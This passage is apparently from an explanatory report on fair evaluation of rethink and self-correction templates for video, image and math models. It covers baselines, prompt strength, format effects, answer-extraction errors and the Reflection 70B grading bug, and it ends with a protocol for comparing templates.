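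If the budget covers only one extra run, direct answering with 256 frames is usually the better choice, because it shows what revision adds when the model gets the input people would use.

The appendix of the VideoAuto-R1 paper gives the scores needed for such a table on VideoMME. The untrained model scored 63.1% with 64 frames and 66.0% with 256, while VideoAuto-R1 scored 64.6% and 67.3%. VideoAuto-R1 with 256 frames therefore scored 4.2 points higher than the untrained model with 64. The system accounts for 1.5 points of that gap when compared at 64 frames, or 1.3 at 256, and the extra frames account for the rest. On LongVideoBench, VideoAuto-R1 was 0.3 points ahead of the untrained model with 64 frames and 0.4 behind with 256.

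The two effects simply add up here, but they don't always. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, training raised VideoMME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.4% with 16 frames, a gain of 4.3 points, and from 59.6% to 61.4% with 64 frames, a gain of 1.8 points. The gain from training more than halved when the model saw more of the video, so a single figure for that gain would leave out this difference. Giving the untrained model 64 frames instead of 16 raised its accuracy by 6.5 points, more than training did with either number of frames.

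*Video-Thinker* (2025) tested three 7-billion-parameter models at 16, 32 and 64 frames each, and most scores rose with more frames. On MMVU, however, VideoAuto-R1's score fell from 69.7% with 64 frames to 68.6% with 256, perhaps because each frame was less sharp.

### What if the template chooses its own input?

Some templates let the model request more evidence, so its later input depends on its earlier output. Giving these templates the same input as the others would remove the feature being tested.

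Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VisionThink*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this with images. The model first receives a reduced copy of the image that takes a quarter of the usual tokens. It then either answers or requests the original, which the software supplies. If it requests the original on a share q of the questions, it uses 0.25 + q times as many image tokens as a model that is always given the original, so it saves tokens only if q is below 75%. Across nine benchmarks it used about 51% as many tokens, which corresponds to requests on roughly a quarter of the questions. On ChartQA, a chart question set, it requested the original so often that it used more tokens than a model that is always given the full image.

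The reward has to keep the model from always or never requesting the original image. With no penalty for requests, the model learned to request every original. With a small fixed penalty, it stopped requesting them, because it could sometimes guess correctly from the small, blurry copy. Yang and colleagues solved this by basing the penalty on the correct responses to each question. If less than 20% of them came from the small copy, answering directly loses 0.1 points. Otherwise, requesting the original loses 0.1 points. For example, if one correct response used the small copy and nine used the original, the share is 10%, so direct answers are penalized.

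Their baselines include the untrained model with the full image, with the reduced image, and with FastV, an older method that discards a fixed share of the image tokens:

| Model and input | Image tokens | ChartQA | OCRBench | Average of nine benchmarks, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, full image | 100% | 79.8 | 81.5 | 100% |
| Untrained, reduced image | 25% | 62.9 | 68.8 | 92.1% |
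| Untrained, FastV | 50% | 72.6 | 75.8 | 95.8% |
| VisionThink | About 51% | 79.8 | 80.8 | 101.4% |

OCRBench tests reading text in images. VisionThink's training probably explains why its average in this table exceeds 100% with half the tokens the original model uses. Unlike the models in the other three rows, it had reinforcement learning and reasons before it answers. Yang and colleagues also trained a version that always sees the full image, and it beat VisionThink on seven of the nine benchmarks they report for both. On MathVista, for example, it scored 71.2 against 67.5. The request feature therefore saves tokens with a fairly small loss of accuracy, as its designers intended.

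A researcher who tests a template of this kind needs a different baseline for each question:

| Question | Baseline to run |
|---|---|
| Does fetching evidence help? | The same trained model with the starting input and no fetching |
| Does the model choose well? | The same amount of extra evidence, chosen at random or at even intervals |
| Is it as good as having everything? | A model with equivalent training and the full input from the start, with both costs reported |
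| Does revising add anything to the evidence itself? | One direct answer from the starting input plus everything the template fetched |

The size of the gain can depend heavily on the baseline. On a test of finding evidence in long videos, TimeSearch-R got 52.1% right using about nine selected frames, while the untrained model got 33.7% from eight evenly spaced ones. TimeSearch-R led by 18.4 points, but it had also been trained and had seen a preview of the video. On LongVideoBench, where the untrained model was given 768 frames, the lead was 4.1 points.

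The last baseline matters most for a rethink step because it shows whether a gain comes from rethinking or from seeing better evidence. The closest published figure is for Reflect-R1's blind verification, in which the model answers from the retrieved frames alone. Its accuracy on LongVideoBench was 56.6%, compared with 62.5% after arbitration. But blind verification withholds the rest of the video and lets the model reply "I don't know", so its score understates the accuracy one direct answer from all the evidence would have.

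Fetching frames can also change both which moments the model sees and how clearly it sees them. CoFIRE's retrieved frames can be about 448 pixels square, while each frame in the preview of a long video is at most about 177 pixels square, so a retrieved frame has up to 6.4 times as many pixels. When a search fixes an answer, the model may have found a new moment in the video or just got a clearer look at one it had already seen. Showing the model sharper versions of randomly chosen preview frames would help distinguish these explanations.

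### Was the first prompt as good as the second?

A rethink prompt often contains instructions that the first prompt left out. The second answer may then be better because of those instructions, not because the model found a mistake. Kamoi and colleagues made this a central point of their survey, which sorted self-correction experiments by whether the setup was realistic and the comparison fair. They found that several successes relied on weak first prompts. Their standard is that revision should improve on the best initial answer the model can produce.

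Huang and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration, using the Self-Refine task with 20 to 30 required concepts. As mentioned earlier, its first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, while the feedback prompt asked the model which ones were missing. Huang and colleagues moved that requirement to the start by telling the model to write a paragraph that includes "ALL" of the concepts. These are the average shares of concepts that appeared in the text:

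| First prompt | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as first published | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| Original, run again by Huang and colleagues | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| Clearer | 81.8% | 75.1% |

With the clearer prompt, the first draft scored higher than every revised version and needed one call to the model instead of seven. Revising it lowered the score by 6.7 points. The first two rows also show how much a baseline can change when someone else repeats the same experiment, probably with a newer version of ChatGPT. The re-run alone cut the gain from 23 points to 8.

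A baseline prompt can also be weak because it asks for too much. Feng and colleagues told the untrained Qwen model to reason before answering, and against that baseline Video-R1's training added 1.8 points on VideoMME with 64 frames. But Liu and colleagues got 63.1% from the same untrained model and number of frames by asking only for the answer, which is 1.7 points more than Video-R1's score. Their frames could also be sharper, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference. But when they re-tested the models on the same inputs, the untrained model answering directly still scored higher.

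Both comparisons are legitimate. The first tests whether training improved the model's reasoning about videos, and the second tests whether someone who wants right answers should use the trained model at all. If a paper reports only the first, readers can easily assume that it also settles the second question.

### Can training just repair damage from the template?

A model that has never seen a format may do badly in it for reasons unrelated to the question. If researchers measure the untrained model only in the new format, later training will seem to improve its reasoning when it mostly teaches the format.

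TimeSearch-R provides a measured case, because Pan and colleagues also tested the untrained model in its usual format. These are scores on VideoMME:

| Model and format | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary answer | 65.1% |
| Untrained, told to search the video as it reasons | 51.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning on examples of searching | 59.2% |
| After plain GRPO as well | 65.1% |
| After the full method instead | 66.6% |

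The search format lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 13.3 points. Training with plain GRPO then raised accuracy within that format by 14.8 points, a net gain of 1.5 that left the model about where it had started. That score comes from before training collapsed and the model stopped searching. The full method also rewards finding frames that are enough to answer the question by themselves, and it ended up ahead of the starting point.

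Math models show the same effect in text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested the Qwen2.5-Math base models with several templates and with none. The models did best when given only the question, scoring about 60% higher on average than with the customary worked examples. A poorly matched template lowered their accuracy, and reinforcement learning then recovered much of the loss. Accuracy rises steeply in such a training run, but the early gains may reflect little new ability.

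Another case is the experiment described earlier, in which training on a single math problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH500 by 37.6 points, to 73.6%. Wang, Yang and colleagues later added a control in which the model learned only to write its answers in the expected format. By their estimate, training on the one problem gave 8.6 points more than learning the format, which is less than a quarter of the total gain. The control therefore scored about 65%, and about 29 of the 37.6 points came from answers that the grader could now read or that the model now finished properly. The remaining 8.6 points are still a surprising gain from one problem.

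Before training, a model can also follow one template more readily than another. Yang and colleagues found that they needed a prompt that already made the model request a sharper image some of the time, because GRPO has no successful requests to reward if none of the responses contain one. They chose the tool-use prompt that Qwen's developers recommend. Another template might do worse in such a comparison only because the base model had never been trained on anything like it, and longer training or a few worked examples could close the gap.

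### Do cut-off and unreadable answers create false gains?

A grader can score an answer only if it can find it. Suppose it can't read a share m of the initial answers and marks them wrong, although a share a of those are right. If the rethink step then restates every answer in a readable form without changing any of them, accuracy rises by:

false gain = m × a

If the answer extractor can't read 5% of the first answers, and 60% of those are right, a rethinking step that only restates them in a readable form seems to add 3 points. The restated answers look like corrections when outcomes are counted, and the apparent gain would also pass a paired significance test because the extraction error is systematic.

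Length limits can cause the same problem, because a second attempt may finish work that the limit interrupted, as Phi-4-reasoning-plus may have done in Zhang's test. They can also favor repeated sampling over methods that rely on one solution, as in Mirzaei's experiments. Raising the limit is better than excluding questions with unfinished answers, because the questions that remain tend to be easier. Liu and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens per response, which was enough to avoid any cut-offs.

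Extraction rules can also misread complete answers. CoFIRE's grader looks for an option letter inside the answer tags. If the tags are missing or faulty, it takes the last option letter that stands alone in the text, and if there is none, it marks the answer wrong. This fallback would misread "The answer is B, not A" as A, while taking the first letter instead would misread "A looks tempting, but the answer is B". An untrained model is more likely to omit the tags, so fallback errors would lower the baseline's score more than the trained system's. For open-ended answers, VisionThink's training used a language model to compare each answer with the correct one. This handles varied wording better, but that model can also make errors.

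The best-known grading error in this area involved Reflection 70B, which Matt Shumer, head of the software company HyperWrite, presented in September 2024 as the best open model in the world. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, trained on data from the company Glaive AI to reason, point out its own mistakes and give its final answer in separate sets of tags. Shumer reported scores of 79.7% on MATH and 99.2% on GSM8K, but outside testers who ran the released model couldn't reproduce the reported results.

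In October, Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published a post-mortem with code and new scores. He had found a bug in the original evaluation code that inflated the results on the two math tests:

| Test | Announced | Corrected | Llama 3.1 70B, as reported by Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

The lead over the original Llama model fell from 11.7 points to 2.8 on MATH, and from 4.1 points to 0.1 on GSM8K. Scores on the other four tests in the announcement changed by less than 3 points. Even the corrected leads are uncertain, since Meta used its own prompts and grader. The 99.2% score on GSM8K should have raised suspicion by itself, because some of the test's official answers are wrong, and a model scoring that high has to give some of those wrong answers.

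Papers can also contain copying errors. One table in the VisionThink paper lists the model's scores as 67.1 on MMVet and 68.5 on RealWorldQA, and another swaps them. The paper's text supports the first table. The swap matters little here, but it raises the apparent gain on MMVet over the untrained model from 5.5 points to 6.9.

Small test sets also add noise to these comparisons. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that math scores depended on the prompt format, the sampling settings and even the hardware. Changing only the random seed, which determines the model's random choices, could move scores on a 30-question contest by several points.

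### A protocol for comparing templates

A researcher who wants to know whether a rethink template beats direct answering could proceed as follows:

1. Decide what to compare: two templates on one model, two ways of training, or two complete systems. Copied scores are acceptable only for complete systems, with the inputs listed beside them.
2. Use one version of the model and one set of questions. For images and video, record how many frames the model received, their size in pixels and the total number of tokens, as well as the limits.
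3. Write the best direct prompt you can. Move into it any requirement that appears only in the rethink prompt, and also test a version that asks for reasoning before the answer. Check whether the "direct" responses contain reasoning anyway.
4. Choose prompts, frame counts and thresholds on separate questions, and give each template the same number of tries.
5. If the inputs have to differ, run both templates on both inputs. If the template fetches its own evidence, add a direct answer from everything it fetched.
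6. If the template involves training, train a direct-answer version on the same questions for as long. Report the untrained model's score in its usual format as well as in the new one.
7. Set length limits high enough that almost every response finishes, and report the share that doesn't.
8. Apply one extraction rule to all answers, initial and final. Read a sample of about 100 outputs per template without knowing which template produced them, plus the outputs that the grader couldn't read. Then score everything again with a second reasonable rule. If the winner changes, the comparison hasn't settled anything.
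9. Save both answers to each question, count fixes and breaks, and use a paired test. Repeat the runs with different seeds, and compare accuracy with what repeated sampling achieves at the same cost.
10. Publish the prompts, the grading code and the raw outputs, so that someone who doubts the extraction rule can apply another one.
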